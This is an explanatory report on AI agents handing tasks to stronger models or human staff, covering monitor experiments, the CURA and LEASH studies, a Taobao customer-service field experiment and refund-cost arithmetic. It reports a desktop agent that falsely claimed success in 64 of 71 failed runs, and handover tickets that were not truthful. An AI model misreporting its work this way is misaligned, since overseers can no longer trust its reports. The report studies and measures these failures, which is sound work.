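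Under the strict measure defined for this experiment, a handover counts only if the evidence supports the diagnosis, the agent has already done whatever useful work it could, and the ticket is complete and truthful. The ticket may quote only error messages that actually appeared and list only attempts the agent made.

| Of 510 blocked runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 83 | 217 |
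| Met the strict measure | 0 | 108 |
| Solved after the handover | 39 | 111 |

No run was solved before a handover, so every success in the last row depended on one. These successes therefore directly measure how useful handovers were compared with not handing over. About half the handovers led to a solved task in both conditions (47% and 51%), close to the model's 50% success rate on tasks with no barrier. The monitor mainly increased the number of handovers and left their usefulness about the same.

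Without the monitor, no handover met the strict measure, but 39 still led to a solution because the script always made the right repair, whatever the ticket contained. A real administrator would have to rely on the ticket, and a false ticket could send her to the wrong fault. The experiment therefore can't show how much a truthful ticket helps.

### Gates and alarms outside the agent

The monitor left the decision to the agent. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies software that makes the decision instead. The study's agent, which carries out desktop tasks, claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed runs. In about 9,100 calls, it never used the option to declare a task impossible.

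A separate stage using the same model did much better. Before the agent changes anything, this stage inspects the files, windows and settings and decides whether the task is feasible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones, which gives a recall of 74% and a precision of 100%. With only 20 refusals, the true precision could be as low as 86%. A refusal helps the user only if someone then changes the task or explains why it can't be done.

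During a run, CURA checks for signs of trouble such as long outputs, unusual screen changes and phrases like "going in circles". Kumar and colleagues set it to raise a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs. It detected 42% of failures, with a median of 31 steps left in the run.

The paper then uses the alarm to bring in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 38 runs. It credits this with recovering 23 of 70 failures, but the number of fully solved tasks rose by only 15, from 290 to 305. The gain of 23 matches that of a perfect alarm, which would predict exactly which runs will fail, so 15 is the safer estimate for the real alarm.

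In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small model starts each desktop task, and Claude Opus 5 takes over if the small model's internal activity looks more like recordings from its earlier failures than from its earlier successes. A stronger model usually improves results wherever it takes over, so the paper compares LEASH with a random rule that hands over the same share of tasks. LEASH's success rate was 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points higher, depending on the small model.

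With one small model, LEASH solved 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 per task, or $0.56 per success. Using Opus 5 throughout solved 72.9% and cost about $0.70 per success. Random handovers recovered 37% to 69% of the gap between the small models and Opus 5, so a comparison with the small model alone would have credited LEASH with gains that came from using Opus 5 more.

These results don't apply directly to people, because Opus 5 is always available, has a known price and can read the agent's recent steps in seconds.

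### When real workers take over

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and dealt with the rest themselves. They had to take over from the agent in the middle of a conversation. The other workers handled all requests without the agent.

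On the standard requests, the agent shortened chats but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided the agent's 11,069 chats by how a worker became involved and matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| How the worker became involved | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
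| Software detected a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper's percentages for duration are unconverted coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of duration. Converting them exactly gives increases of 21%, 50% and 10%, and a fall of 48% for chats without a handover.

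After technical handovers, workers matched the quality of chats handled entirely by people, but they didn't after emotional ones. They also seemed to try less after emotional handovers, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. By a model judge's ratings, they also looked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though their empathy scores were about the same.

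Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers thought it was too late to rescue these chats, because the software usually detected frustration late. Pay may also have contributed. For standard requests, workers earned a fixed amount per chat with no bonus for quality, so they earned nothing extra for a long, difficult conversation.

The comparison by type of handover is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned workers to the AI system but didn't randomly assign chats to types of handover. Matching on customer, worker and chat characteristics can't ensure that the customers were equally angry. Some customers in the emotional group may have given low ratings no matter who served them, so part of the 0.93-point drop may have nothing to do with the AI or the handover.

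The comparison shows how chats that began with the AI and ended with a person differ from chats that a person handled throughout. The refund shop needs to know whether a handover is better than leaving the chat with the AI. The experiment can't show this because it has no group of similar chats in which the software detected a problem but no worker took over. An emotional handover could lead to a poor rating and still be much better than no handover.

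### What the figures assume about people

The refund calculation assumes that staff are always available. If they can take only 300 cases, they should start with the 200 rejected runs, which are worth $12.50 each after staff time, and then take accepted runs that met an error, which are worth $5.36 each. A queue makes each handover cost more because customers wait and staff put off other work. The shop can account for this by raising h. Handing over a rejected run is worthwhile if the handover costs less than $16.50, and the limit for an accepted run that met an error is $9.36.

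The Alibaba experiment shows that an AI system can also affect employees' other work. Workers with the system finished the chats it couldn't handle slightly faster, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. The workers switched away from these chats less often, probably because the AI had taken over part of their load. An evaluation limited to escalated cases would miss this gain, as well as any loss from handovers that kept interrupting other work.

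A person who takes over needs to know what the agent has already done. If the ticket doesn't mention that the agent has issued a refund, the person may issue another. If they have to reconstruct the whole run and the case takes twice as long, its cost rises from $4 to $8, and handing it over saves money only when the chance of failure exceeds 40%. Both groups of refunds would still be worth handing over, but many borderline requests would not.

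Staff also make mistakes. If they get 90% of requests right, whether or not the agent's result was already correct, they leave 45 wrong refunds among the 450 handovers, in addition to the 18 they never see. The cost per correct outcome then rises from $2.76 to $3.85 with the agent, and from $4.00 to $6.67 if the same staff handle all 1,000 requests. Assuming that staff make no mistakes therefore understates the cost of handovers, but it understates the cost of working without the agent by more.

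To check these assumptions, the shop has to record more than the number of handovers. Before changing anything in a finished run handed to them, staff can note whether the agent's result was right, which gives the precision. To measure the recall, the shop needs to audit the requests that nobody escalated. It also needs someone to audit the staff's own results without knowing whether a person or the agent produced them.

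If the agent hands a task over halfway through, nobody sees how its run would have ended. The shop can let the agent finish on a test copy of its systems and compare its result with the staff's. The copy can't reproduce everything. For example, a simulated customer won't get angry the way a real one does. For requests where a mistake is cheap and easy to reverse, the shop could instead randomly choose which go to staff and which stay with the agent, then audit both groups.
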